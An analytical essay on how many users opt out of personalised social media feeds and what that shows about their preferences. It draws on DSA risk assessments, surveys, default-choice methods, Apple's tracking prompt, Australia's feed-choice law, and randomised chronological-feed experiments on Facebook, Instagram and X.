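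A platform could make the switch a better measure by separating the choices it now combines. It could give one random group of users the usual two options, and another group the same two plus a feed ranked by topics they had chosen. If many more people in the second group opted out of profiling, the people in the first group had mostly stayed with it to keep a well-ranked feed. If hardly anyone did, the platform could say with more confidence that its users don't mind being profiled.

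## How many people switch, and what that share can show

Such a test would start from the share of people who opt out today. No large platform appears ever to have published that share for its EU users. In August 2025, two years after the first platforms had to offer a feed without profiling, the European Commission was still looking for outside researchers to find out what it was.

The platforms' DSA risk assessments would be a natural place to report how many people switch off personalised feeds. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, compared the 2025 assessments for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok with internal documents from American lawsuits over harm to young users. They found that the assessments describe many user controls but give little evidence of whether these work. The closest figure is TikTok's count of people in the EU who had filtered out keywords or hashtags,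 which was 2,619,937 in March 2025. That is just under 2% of the 135.9 million monthly users in the Commission's more recent list. Filtering only adjusts a profiled feed, so this share does not show how many people switched theirs off.

The belief that few people opt out therefore rests mainly on the 2024 workshop, where Cunningham and colleagues heard that at most a few percent of people on most platforms used any ranking control beyond following an account. If those controls included a chronological option, at most a few percent of people on those platforms used it. The figure isn't specific to any named platform or to the EU, and it predates the easier switch that Meta introduced in the Netherlands in January 2026.

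### How many people use other optional tools

The American lawsuits produced no figure for non-profiled feeds, but they did produce figures for other tools. Chapman and Steinberg collected these, mostly from reports by the plaintiffs' expert witnesses:

| Tool | Date | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok screen-time breaks | January 2024 to January 2025 | About 1.5% of users |
| TikTok sleep reminders | January 2024 to January 2025 | 0.7% to 1.8% of users |
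| TikTok daily limit reminders, on by default | January 2024 to January 2025 | 77% to 91% of users |
| Instagram "Take a Break" reminders | Undated | 0.4% of teenagers |
| Instagram parental supervision | March 2025 | 0.38% of young US users |
| Instagram "Not Interested" control | November 2023 to April 2024 | 0.029% of users |

When users had to turn a tool on themselves, fewer than 2% did. This pattern is consistent, although much of the data covers only the United States and the companies had not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence. If 2% of people used a feed switch, it would be one of the more popular optional tools on these apps, so that figure alone would tell us little about what people think of feeds in particular.

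The exception is TikTok's daily limit reminder, which the company turned on for everyone in 2023. We can't conclude that the 77% of users who left it on wanted it. Most of them probably never thought about it, or didn't bother to turn it off because it was easy to dismiss.

Both companies understood fairly well how a tool's design would affect its use. Before Instagram launched Take a Break, Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn it on. TikTok's leadership at first approved screen-time tools only if they reduced time on the app by no more than 5%. One of the plaintiffs' experts counted seven steps to change the settings. A company that can predict uptake can also choose a design that keeps it low, although nothing in these documents shows that either company did so with its feed switch.

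Between 20% and 59% of TikTok users, depending on the expert report, told the company they wanted more tools for managing screen time. Only 37% knew that TikTok had any.

### What people tell pollsters

Many more people object to personalisation in surveys than switch it off, but the number who object depends on who asks and how. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024), an academic survey, asked people which kind of feed they would choose. Campaigners commissioned a YouGov poll, published as People v. Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender* (2024). Two trade associations paid for the other surveys. BVDW, which represents German digital businesses, paid for *Let's get personal*, and CCIA, which represents technology companies, paid for *How EU Consumers Experience Online Personalisation and Dark Patterns* (2025).

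| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Contesting personalized recommender systems* | 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US, autumn 2022 | Which of three kinds of feed they would prefer | 56% one of two personalised feeds, 19% random content, 25% don't know |
| People v. Big Tech | 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, spring 2024 | Whether platforms should stop profiling by default and show what users decide they want to see | 61% in favour, 9% against |
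| BVDW | 1,000 internet users in Germany, summer 2025 | Whether it is appropriate for companies to use personalisation | 67% appropriate, 21% inappropriate, 12% don't know |
| CCIA | 10,500 people in 12 European countries, published October 2025 | The use of their data to personalise services, and how useful such services are | 24% opposed, over 70% find them useful |

YouGov's respondents read that behavioural profiling means platforms "monitoring" what they read and watch, and their activity across the internet, to keep them on the platform for longer. The proposed alternative was a feed based on content that users decide they want to see. This wording made the current system sound unattractive and mentioned no drawbacks of the alternative, such as missing posts they would have liked or having to scroll past many brand posts to find one from a friend.

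The 61% average also gives Ireland, France and Germany equal weight, although Ireland has only about five million people. Support in Ireland was 77%, so France and Germany must have averaged about 53%. Weighting by population would lower the overall figure to roughly 54%, which is still six times the share who opposed the proposal.

By contrast, BVDW's wording leans in favour of personalisation. After an initial round of questions, respondents read a short explanation of personalisation. The published example, about streaming services, describes suggestions tailored to the viewer and says people can choose whether to share their information and change their minds later. It doesn't mention keeping people on the service for longer.

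Unlike the other three studies, the BVDW study showed people a personalised and a generic version of the same page, at first without explaining the difference. Averaged across six kinds of service, 56% to 58% picked the personalised version as more relevant, more interesting or the one they would rather see. The majority was smaller when people compared actual pages than when they judged whether personalisation was appropriate. Real platforms know far more about their users than the researchers did, so more people might have preferred a real personalised feed.

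The campaigners' and the industry's results are compatible, because someone can think it appropriate for Instagram to personalise her feed and also think that Instagram should ask her first. BVDW concludes that people want to understand personalisation rather than ban it, and greater transparency was the most popular change, chosen by 52%. But 39% wanted stricter laws on collecting and using data for personalisation, while 17% wanted fewer restrictions. Asked which benefits of personalisation they valued, only 15% of people chose tailored social media feeds, compared with 40% for avoiding irrelevant content and 38% for saving time.

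CCIA's result has less bearing on feeds because its examples of useful personalised services are streaming platforms and online marketplaces. Someone who likes a shop's suggestions for printer ink may feel differently about a feed based on her reading about divorce.

The academic survey comes closest to the choice that Article 38 requires platforms to offer. Respondents picked one of three ways to fill their feeds: recommendations based on the choices of similar users, recommendations based on what they had watched or read before, or random content. The random feed was the only non-personalised option, and it is worse than anything platforms actually offer. Instagram's Following view, for example, contains only accounts the user chose. The survey may therefore have understated demand for a decent non-personalised feed. On the other hand, choosing a random feed in a survey is easier than using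 one, and *Contesting personalized recommender systems* warns that people may not act on their stated intentions.

Excluding those who answered "don't know", 26% chose the random feed. The share was significantly above average in Germany, the only EU country in the survey. The share who wanted to opt out varied little between platforms, from 16.1% on the video app Kwai to 20.9% on Facebook. So if 10% of users opted out on one large platform and 1% on another, the design of the switches would be a more likely cause of the difference than users' tastes.

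Far less is known about how many people have heard of the DSA's right to a feed without profiling. None of the four surveys includes that number in its main results, and the academic one took place before the right came into force. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* cites earlier studies in which fewer than half of users in Germany, the UK and the US knew that recommender systems curate their feeds at all. People who don't know that software chooses the posts they see are unlikely to look for a way to turn it off.

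### A formula for uptake

A simple model helps to explain how a fifth of people could want to opt out while only a few percent do. A user switches if she knows about the option and expects to gain more from it than the effort of switching costs her. So:

uptake = share aware × share of those aware whose gain exceeds the effort

Suppose 20% of users know about the switch, and for 10% of those the gain is worth the effort. Uptake is then 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%. The share of all users who would prefer the alternative if switching took no effort could be 15%, 40% or 60% without changing uptake.

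Very different situations can produce the same result:

| Share aware | Share of those aware whose gain exceeds the effort | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 40% | 2% |

The platforms' account of low uptake resembles the first row, in which everyone knows about the switch and almost nobody wants it. The digital-rights groups' account is closer to the third. Even a precise uptake figure can't show which account is right.

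TikTok's data allow a rough estimate of how much low awareness limits the use of screen-time breaks. If we assume that the 37% of users who knew about its screen-time tools knew about breaks, then about 4% of those who knew about breaks turned them on (1.5 / 37). Telling everyone else would raise uptake from 1.5% to about 4%, provided that the newly informed were as likely to turn breaks on. Lack of awareness would therefore explain only a small part of the gap between 1.5% and the 20% or more who said they wanted more tools. The rest would have to come from the effort involved, from tools that people did not think would help, or from people who did not much mean what they told the company.

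Users who are newly told about the switch would probably be less likely to use it than those who already know, because people who dislike profiling are more likely to look for a way out of it. Suppose that a fifth of users know about the switch and 10% of them opt out, but only 3% of the rest would do so if they knew how. Telling everyone would then raise uptake from 2% to 4.4%, rather than to the 10% that the formula gives if we assume the two groups are alike.

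The academic survey gives some support for this. For each extra point on a five-point scale of awareness of algorithmic recommendations, the odds of choosing the random feed were 17% higher, which would raise a 25% chance to 28%. Attitudes mattered much more, with one extra point in favour of recommendations lowering a 25% chance to about 13%. But knowing that algorithms rank posts is different from knowing where the switch is. The survey also can't establish the direction of cause, since people who dislike algorithms may also read more about them.

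Platforms could measure the effect of effort directly by telling randomly chosen groups about the switch and varying the number of steps each group needs to reach it. If uptake were 4% with seven steps and 12% with one, the longer route would be deterring at least two-thirds of the people who would use a one-step switch. The Dutch interface change made the control both easier to find and permanent once chosen, so even Meta's own before-and-after figures could not fully separate the effect of awareness from that of effort.

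Even a one-step switch requires users to think about which feed they want, and many will never bother. The only way to learn about these users is to change the default.

### Comparing opposite defaults

In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), the economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck set out a method for inferring people's preferences when their choices depend partly on something that shouldn't affect what they want, such as which option a company has made the default. The method compares choices under opposite defaults.

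In a hypothetical example, a platform randomly divides new users into two groups. Everyone can change feeds with a single tap. One group starts with a personalised feed, and 3% of its members switch to the non-profiled one. The other starts with the non-profiled feed, and 55% switch to the personalised one.

| Starting feed | End on the non-profiled feed | End on the personalised feed |
|---|---|---|
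| Personalised | 3% | 97% |
| Non-profiled | 45% | 55% |

Because the platform assigned people at random, the two groups should contain the same mix of users. The method then needs an assumption that nobody defies defaults, meaning that nobody would reject whichever feed the platform gave them just because the platform had chosen it. With that assumption, the results divide users into three types:

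- 3% choose the non-profiled feed whichever feed they start with.
- 55% choose the personalised feed whichever feed they start with.
- The remaining 42% keep whatever they are given.

The first two types have shown which feed they prefer, but the 42% have not. The share of users who prefer the non-profiled feed is therefore between 3%, if all of the 42% would prefer the personalised feed, and 45%, if all of them would prefer the non-profiled one.

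That range is wide, but it is much more informative than the 3% alone, which is all that a platform with a personalised default can observe. Given only the 3%, anything up to 100% of users might prefer the non-profiled feed. The second group shows that most users don't, because 55% made the effort to leave it. The experiment could therefore show that the platforms are right on the main question, but that the uptake figure understates demand for the non-profiled feed, perhaps by a lot.

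Among the people who made a consistent choice, 3 out of 58, or about 5%, prefer the non-profiled feed. That share is a good estimate for everyone, and so narrows the range, only if people who follow defaults have the same tastes as people who don't. There is reason to doubt this, since people who keep whatever they are given may care less, be busier, or know less about how feeds work.

One way to learn about people who follow the default, Goldin and Reck suggest, is to find something that makes them less likely to follow it without changing what they want. The platform could send half of each group a neutral reminder after two weeks that both feeds exist. Suppose that among those who get it, 10% now leave the personalised default and 70% leave the non-profiled one. The share who follow defaults has then fallen from 42% to 20%. The reminder prompted 22% of users to choose, with 7% choosing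 the non-profiled feed and 15% the personalised one, so about a third of those it prompted wanted the non-profiled feed. If the remaining 20% resemble these people rather than those who chose without a reminder, around 16% of all users prefer the non-profiled feed. That is three times the estimate from consistent choosers and eight times the uptake in the earlier example.

It seems safe to assume that most people don't switch out of defiance, though a few who distrust a platform might leave any feed it picked for them. A more awkward problem is that a default can look like advice. Someone may keep the non-profiled feed because she believes the company thinks it is better for her. The default would then have influenced her opinion, as well as keeping her there through inertia.

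The method also doesn't distinguish considered choices from impulsive ones. The 55% who leave the non-profiled feed might include people who switched late at night because it had run out of interesting posts, and who would have been happier the next morning if they had gone to bed instead. To get closer to their considered preferences, a platform would need to look at when they switched and ask them about it later.

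No large platform appears to have published an experiment of this kind on its feed. TikTok's screen-time tools give a rough idea of how uncertain the share of people who want a setting could be. If the daily limit reminder had been optional and as unpopular as screen-time breaks, 1.5% of users would have turned it on. When it was on by default, at least 77% kept it. The share who wanted it could then be anywhere from 1.5% to 77% or more. A change of feed affects every visit, so more people would presumably bother to choose.

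### What Apple's tracking prompt changed

For years, iPhone users could turn on a setting called Limit Ad Tracking to restrict apps' use of an identifier that helps advertisers follow them from one app to another. It was off by default and several steps deep in the phone's menus. Since April 2021, Apple has required apps to ask permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. The user sees a pop-up with two buttons, one to allow tracking and one to ask the app not to track.

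Analytics firms generally estimated that between a fifth and a third of iPhone users in the United States had turned on the old setting. Their estimates of how many people refuse the prompt have ranged from about half to more than four-fifths, partly because the firms differ in how they count people who never see it. Even the lowest of these estimates is well above the share who used the old setting.

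In terms of the formula, the prompt made almost everyone aware of the choice and reduced the effort to one tap. The number of Americans opposed to tracking presumably did not double in the spring of 2021, though publicity about the change may have persuaded some. This is good evidence that the share of people who use a buried setting can be far lower than the share who will refuse when asked.

We should be careful about applying the results of Apple's tracking prompt to feeds. Refusing to be tracked changes almost nothing the user can see, because the app works as before and only the advertisements become less relevant. Refusing a personalised feed changes most of what is on the screen. Apple also wrote the question, and a social media company would not have picked the word "track". If the prompt had asked whether people wanted more relevant advertisements, more of them would surely have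 agreed.

The comparison also provides some evidence in the platforms' favour. If even a fifth of iPhone users found and used a setting several steps deep, a setting can be hard to find without uptake falling to 2%. Ad tracking had years of bad publicity, which may have sent people looking for the setting, whereas few newspapers have explained how to turn off YouTube's recommendations. But part of the difference may be that people dislike tracking by advertisers more than they dislike personalised feeds.

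### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia may soon provide a much closer test. Its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The law is mostly about protecting people, especially children, from serious harm online, but it also provides for users to choose what they see when they open a social media app.

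The government had announced that part in September, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026). Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice between two default feeds, one that includes personalised recommendations and one that shows the friends and creators they follow. The choice is for people over 16. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said that platforms would have to respect it, so someone who picks the second feed should not have to choose it again the next day.

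This is an active choice, and the government rejected a stronger alternative. Nukta reported that the Greens and the campaign group Teach Us Consent wanted personalised feeds off until a user agreed to them. Wells expects many people to keep recommendations, saying "a lot of Australians will want to choose the algorithm." She said technology companies should offer them that choice.

The government has yet to make the rules on which services must offer the choice and how their controls work. The vote gave the minister power to set these rules, according to GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026). The wider duty of care takes effect after a 12-month transition, in late 2027 at the earliest. The maximum penalty for breaching it is A$109.2 million or 5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Opposition leader Angus Taylor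 has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election, which could leave less than two years of data.

The Australian choice also differs from the one in Article 38. As GeekRadar points out, the second option determines which accounts supply the posts, but not how the service orders them or what information it collects. Unless the rules forbid it, Instagram could keep predicting which friends' posts a user will like and put those at the top, so people who turned down recommended posts from strangers would still have a profiled feed. If many people chose the second option, it would show that they want to see the accounts they follow, but much less about whether they object to profiling. The rules could separate these preferences by offering followed accounts both with and without personalised ranking.

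The share also depends heavily on how people who ignore the notification are counted. Suppose that out of 1,000 existing users, 250 choose a feed of accounts they follow, 350 choose recommendations, and 400 close the notification and keep the personalised feed they had. A platform could correctly report that 75% of its users have personalised feeds, and a campaigner could correctly reply that 42% of those who made a choice rejected them.

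The 400 are the same kind of people as the 42% who follow defaults in the earlier example, and the same method would work for them. The rules could require platforms to randomly assign half of those who ignore the notification to each feed, then count how many switch in each direction. If that seems too intrusive, platforms could remind a random half of these users a month later and report what they chose. Otherwise, the old default will decide the outcome for everyone who doesn't answer.

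New users need separate figures. Someone who has just joined Instagram follows nobody, so a feed of followed accounts would be empty and she has good reason to choose recommendations, whatever she thinks of them. Her choice would be better evidence of her preference a few months later, once she followed some accounts and had used the app for a while. Existing users have the opposite problem, because many of them follow dull accounts that ranking hid as they built up their lists.

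The wording and layout of the notification will also affect how many people switch, as Apple's prompt shows. Instagram's head warned Australian journalists that engagement can halve without ranking, so the platform has an obvious interest in how the options are worded. If each platform writes its own notification, differences between their results may reflect the wording. A standard text would avoid this, and showing the two options in random order would prevent either from gaining an overall advantage by coming first.

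To make the choice a real test, platforms would need to publish how many people saw the notification, how many picked each feed, and how many closed it without choosing. They would also need to report how many were still using their chosen feed after one month and after six, and at what time of day the others left it. If, in the morning, many people chose the feed of accounts they follow, then went back to recommendations late in the evening, that would support the view that impulse keeps people on ranked feeds. If they went back at all hours and stayed there, the simpler explanation would be that they had tried the alternative and liked it less.

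## What happens when people are moved to a chronological feed

Australia's figures are at least a year away and will cover only people who chose a feed or ignored a notification. Academics have already run experiments that assigned people to a feed at random, on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and on X in 2023, so that a difference between the groups at the end would be due to the feed rather than to the sort of person who opts out. These experiments give good evidence of what people do and see without ranking, but much weaker evidence of whether they are better off.

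### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Guess and colleagues recruited American adults in August 2020 through survey invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. Participants agreed to share their platform activity, and the researchers invited them to complete five surveys and to let software track their internet use elsewhere. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December, a random group on each platform saw the newest posts first, and the rest kept the usual ranked feed.

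Meta's researchers worked on the project, but the company could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say on what they published. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous. He also said Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers" (Prithvi Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

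The participants were unusual. For a companion experiment on reshared posts, the project advertised to 14.6 million Facebook users, and 1.3% consented. Frequent users are also more likely to see an invitation on Facebook. Guess and colleagues weighted their main estimates by characteristics such as friend count and days active to better approximate the effect on all users, but weighting can't correct for whatever led this small share of people to consent.

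### How far use fell

People moved to the chronological feed spent less time on the two platforms, but the fall was much smaller than some newspapers reported. According to Dawn's *Facebook’s algorithm doesn’t alter users’ beliefs* (2023), they spent "around half the amount of time" there that the others did.

The confusion probably comes from how the researchers expressed time spent. The project's own summary, the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), compares both groups with the average American who used the platform at least monthly. People with the ranked feed spent 73% more time than that average, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. So the excess over the average roughly halved, but total time did not. If the average user spends 100 minutes, the two groups spent 173 and 137:

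fall in time spent = 1 − 137/173 ≈ 21%

Cunningham and colleagues report that use fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, averaged over the three months. Even with a chronological feed, these volunteers therefore used Facebook more than a typical American user did with a ranked one.

Adam Mosseri warned in September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% without ranking. The 10% fall in time spent on Instagram, in the one test that outsiders helped to run, makes 50% look like an extreme case. However, Mosseri was talking about engagement and not only time, and Instagram has changed since 2020.

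Some of the lost time went to rival apps. Iyer's primer reports that people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok (2.19 extra hours over the whole study) and 20% more on YouTube (5.63 extra hours). That is about a minute and a half more a day on TikTok and just under four minutes more on YouTube.

Platforms can argue that this result suggests people valued the ranked feed, since those who lost it went looking for another. Critics can answer that people who scroll out of habit will move to whichever app best satisfies that habit. On either reading, the drop in time spent on Facebook overstates how much less people scrolled overall. TikTok and YouTube still had their ranked feeds, so a law that gives people a non-profiled option on every large platform might have a different effect from an experiment that changes only one.

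### What people saw instead

The chronological feed changed the mix of posts, and not in a direction that either side would have chosen. The project's summary gives these figures:

| Kind of content | Share of Facebook feeds | Change with chronological feed | Share of Instagram feeds | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
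| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

These are relative changes, so the 68.8% increase means untrustworthy sources went from roughly 2.6% of posts to 4.4%. This was probably a minor change for most people. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), a later paper from the same project, found that the average user saw little of this content and that exposure was highly concentrated. Cutting exposure by about 70% had no measurable effect on people's attitudes.

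The chronological feed would have been better for a Facebook user tired of insults and worse for one tired of dubious news. If both used Facebook less, the time they spent on it would not show this difference.

Guess and colleagues expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation, political knowledge and political participation, but they found no significant change in any of these. In an interview for *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* (Grossmann, 2023), Guess pointed out that some people had been on Facebook for more than a decade before the researchers changed their feeds for three months.

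He also explained that the team picked newest-first order because it is a simple rule that people understand, and because both Facebook and Twitter once used it. That makes it a convenient comparison, but not necessarily a good feed. In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's*, Iyer and Schroeder (2023) argue that it is a poor one. Ravi Iyer worked on Facebook's ranking for more than four years. He and Juliana Schroeder observe that Facebook's pool of posts makes sense only with ranking, because it includes posts from every group a user has joined and comments by every friend. They expect a newest-first feed of friends' original posts would "likely perform very differently".

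The companion experiment supports them on one point, that a non-profiled feed need not contain as much dubious material as the chronological feed that was tested. Removing reshared posts from the ranked feed reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, and a non-profiled feed could leave out reshares too. But people also spent about 5% less time on Facebook without reshares, and they knew less about the news, because reshares had carried more trustworthy content than untrustworthy content. Changing which posts a feed can show therefore also affects how much people use it, regardless of how the posts are ordered.

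### Facebook's emergency changes

Meta temporarily altered Facebook's ranked feed during part of the comparison. Around the election, it made 63 "break-glass" changes to the ranking to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the changes undermine the finding about untrustworthy content, because they made the chronological feed look worse by comparison.

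Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020 to early March 2021. About 51 of the experiment's 91 days were in that period. If the emergency changes caused the whole drop and affected only the ranked feed, then the ranked feed's average share of untrustworthy content was roughly 13% below normal during the experiment. The chronological feed would then have shown roughly 46% more untrustworthy content than a normal ranked feed, instead of 69% more.

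So the criticism makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. The estimate is also rough, because Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources differently from Guess and colleagues and counted only views of news articles. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge in election misinformation could have distorted their figure, and that the exact timing of most of the changes isn't public.

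The original paper acknowledged that its results might differ under a ranking system other than the usual one. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this caveat doesn't address the problem, which is that the usual system changed partway through the study.

The emergency changes may also have affected how long people spent on the ranked feed, which matters more for understanding their preferences. Bagchi and colleagues cite some Facebook employees who said the company withdrew the changes to promote growth. If the changes did make the feed less engaging, people would have spent longer on the normal ranked feed, and 21% is an underestimate of how much use falls without it. The episode also shows how little users know about what they are accepting when they leave ranking on. Meta made the ranked feed more reliable in November and less reliable a few months later, while users' settings stayed the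 same.

### Switching the algorithm on and off at X

The Facebook experiment could only test removing ranking, because everyone started with a ranked feed. On X, formerly Twitter, researchers could also test adding it, because some users had already chosen the "Following" tab over the ranked "For you" tab.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Americans who used X at least several times a month, recruited by the polling company YouGov. In July 2023 the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of X's two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The results cover the 4,965 people who completed both surveys. About 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

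At the start, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% were using the chronological one, far more than the few percent who used ranking controls on most of the platforms at the 2024 workshop. Active users in one country reported this themselves, and some may have switched between tabs, but it is still evidence against the idea that hardly anyone will use an alternative. On X, the alternative was a tab on the home page, and newest-first order has obvious advantages for many people following the news.

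People who used the chronological feed were, on average, older than people on the ranked feed, more likely to have a college degree and more likely to use X for hard news. They also opened X slightly more often, so someone comparing the two groups without an experiment might have concluded that chronological feeds increase use.

The experiment found the reverse, but only clearly in one direction:

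| | Moved from chronological to ranked | Moved from ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Change in engagement (standard deviations) | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Used X at least as much as before | 82%, against 77% of those who stayed | 79%, against 81% of those who stayed |
| Political opinions | More conservative on policy priorities, investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine | No significant change |
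| Accounts followed | More conservative accounts, especially activists | No significant change |

The first column covers people who had left X's default ranked feed for the chronological one. When the researchers moved them back to the ranked feed, their engagement went up. This result is important for the preference gap because, if engagement measured what people want, losing the feed they had chosen should have lowered it.

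Ranking may have held their attention in a way they had been trying to avoid. Or they may have misjudged it, or last tried it years ago when it was worse, and found they liked it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because participants were paid to stay on the feed they were using. A platform could do so by checking which tab the same people used a month after the payments stopped. On either explanation, users' initial choice conflicted with their engagement, and someone with only the engagement data would have concluded that they had wanted the ranked feed all along.

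Among people who started on the ranked feed, the fall in engagement was too small to distinguish from no change. This is compatible with the larger fall on Facebook, because the X experiment relied on people's own reports and some participants did not stick to their assigned feed, whereas Meta logged every minute. X may also lose less without ranking because it has always been a place for short posts about what is happening now. In Pisani and colleagues' simulation of political retweeting on Italian Twitter, a chronological feed reduced retweets by an average of only 1.5 per user, and engagement rose in a third of the runs.

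### Why switching off does not undo switching on

Seven weeks of X's ranked feed shifted people's political opinions, but seven weeks without it did not shift them back. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed includes posts from accounts people don't follow, and it shows more conservative content and more political activists than the chronological feed. Some people follow the activists they find there and keep seeing their posts after switching to the chronological feed.

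Suppose a user follows a list of accounts, L₀, and ranking leads her to follow a longer list, L₁. Then three situations are possible:

never ranked: newest first, from L₀

ranked: chosen by the algorithm, from L₁ and from strangers

switched off: newest first, from L₁

An experiment that switches ranking off compares people who lost ranking with people who kept it. It can't show what their feeds would be like if they had never had ranking, and past ranking can make a large difference to a chronological feed. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, some spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed and others stayed where they were. At the end, the chronological feed would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts for those who had been moved than for those who had stayed.

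That comparison covers only the few hundred people who let the researchers record their feeds. The lopsided results may also have another explanation. The people whom the researchers moved to the personalised feed had earlier chosen the chronological one, unlike the people moved the other way, so the two groups may differ in ways that affect how they respond, such as how much they want control. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, but they acknowledge they can't rule out differences in personality.

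If ranking influences which accounts users follow, turning it off doesn't fully remove its effect, because the chronological feed is still built from those accounts. This could bias a comparison of the two feeds in either direction. A user may follow accounts that ranking promoted because they are hard to resist, which would keep her scrolling and make the feeds look more alike than they are. Or she may follow many dull accounts that ranking had hidden from her, as the Facebook employee's remarks about friendship suggest, which would make chronological ordering look worse than it is.

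It also makes her reflective preference harder to determine. Suppose she follows three activists she met through the ranked feed, and by September she is glad to see their posts. The algorithm may have found people she would always have wanted to hear from, or seven weeks of their posts may have changed what she wants to hear. In either case, she would endorse the feed in September and might have refused it in July.

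### Are people happier afterwards?

Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction before and after, and found that switching feeds in either direction had no significant effect on wellbeing. This doesn't prove that ranking is harmless or that losing it does no harm. Going by the published estimates and p-values, the results are compatible with ranking having lowered wellbeing by up to about 0.1 standard deviations among people who switched to it.

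Facebook had the same difficulty with a larger sample. Iyer and Schroeder describe an internal study in which big changes to the algorithm had no detectable effect on wellbeing or on how meaningful people found their time. The researchers concluded that they probably couldn't rely on general surveys of sentiment, and suggested asking about specific experiences with content.

Regret about a particular visit would be a better measure, but neither of the two academic experiments was designed to measure it. Grossmann asked Guess whether the falls in engagement meant that people are wrong about what they want to see. Guess answered that revealed preferences may differ from stated ones, and that his team had not run the experiments needed to study longer-term satisfaction.

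### Does using an app less make someone worse off?

A fall in the time people spend on a feed doesn't necessarily mean they are worse off. In economics, a fall in use is often a sign of a loss. If a café changes its coffee and regulars come less often, the new coffee is probably worse. But time is also what people give up to use a feed, and they can spend less of it for several reasons.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user spends 50 minutes a day on a ranked feed and 40 on a chronological one, which is roughly the fall on Facebook. Call the net value of a minute the amount by which it beats whatever else she could have done with it. On the ranked feed, the first minute has a net value of 2 points, and the value declines steadily as she gets through the best posts. Three stories fit the same fall:

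1. Every post is worse without ranking. The net value now starts at 1.6 and reaches zero at 40 minutes, where she stops. On the ranked feed it reached zero at 50.
2. The posts are as good as before, but they run out at 40 minutes.
3. On both feeds the net value reaches zero at 30 minutes and then turns negative. She carries on out of impulse, for 20 minutes too long with ranking and 10 minutes too long without it.

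Adding up the net value of each minute gives her total for the day:

| Story | Total with ranked feed | Total with chronological feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse posts | 50 | 32 | −18 |
| Posts run out | 50 | 48 | −2 |
| Less impulsive scrolling | 17 | 27 | +10 |

In all three stories, use falls by 20%, but the user loses more than a third of the value in the first, loses almost nothing in the second, and gains in the third. She loses so little in the second because, when someone stops by choice, her last few minutes were barely worth having. Most of the loss in the first story comes from the 40 minutes she still spends, each of which is now less good, and a record of time spent doesn't show that loss.

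The Facebook results probably reflect a mixture of these explanations. The increase in untrustworthy posts and the messy pool of posts fit the first, at least for some users. The move to TikTok and YouTube is weak evidence against the third. People who were glad to be released from scrolling would not obviously scroll more elsewhere, although someone with a strong habit might.

Participants in the experiments agreed to join a study, but they did not choose the chronological feed. People who do choose it may be unusual, as X's chronological users were. Even with a perfect measure of welfare, the results would therefore apply better to a change of default than to an opt-out.

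Iyer's primer notes that people with the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked, so the algorithm continued to influence them indirectly. As with the platforms' holdout groups, the results can't show what the service would be like if everyone switched.

### Results that would separate the four readings

All four explanations of low uptake are compatible with a fall in use, so finding another fall on another platform would do little to settle the dispute. They differ in what they predict about people's judgements of their time, and about which feed they would keep:

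| Reading | Asked whether the last visit was worth the time | Free to pick either feed from tomorrow, with no default |
|---|---|---|
| Users want ranking | Fewer say yes on the chronological feed | Most go back to ranking |
| Switches are hidden and the alternatives poor | Fewer say yes on a bare newest-first feed, but not on a better non-profiled one | Far more stay than had ever opted out, particularly on the better feed |
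| Engagement serves impulse | More say yes, although they use the service less | Many stay, especially if returning to ranking takes a few minutes |
| On/off is the wrong question | Answers vary with what each person disliked | Many choose a third feed if there is one |

The existing results give some support to each reading. People's move to other ranked apps favours the first. The 24% of X users on the chronological feed favours the second, and the rise in engagement when researchers took that feed away favours the third. The Facebook results favour the fourth, since a single change in feed order led to both less abuse and more dubious news.

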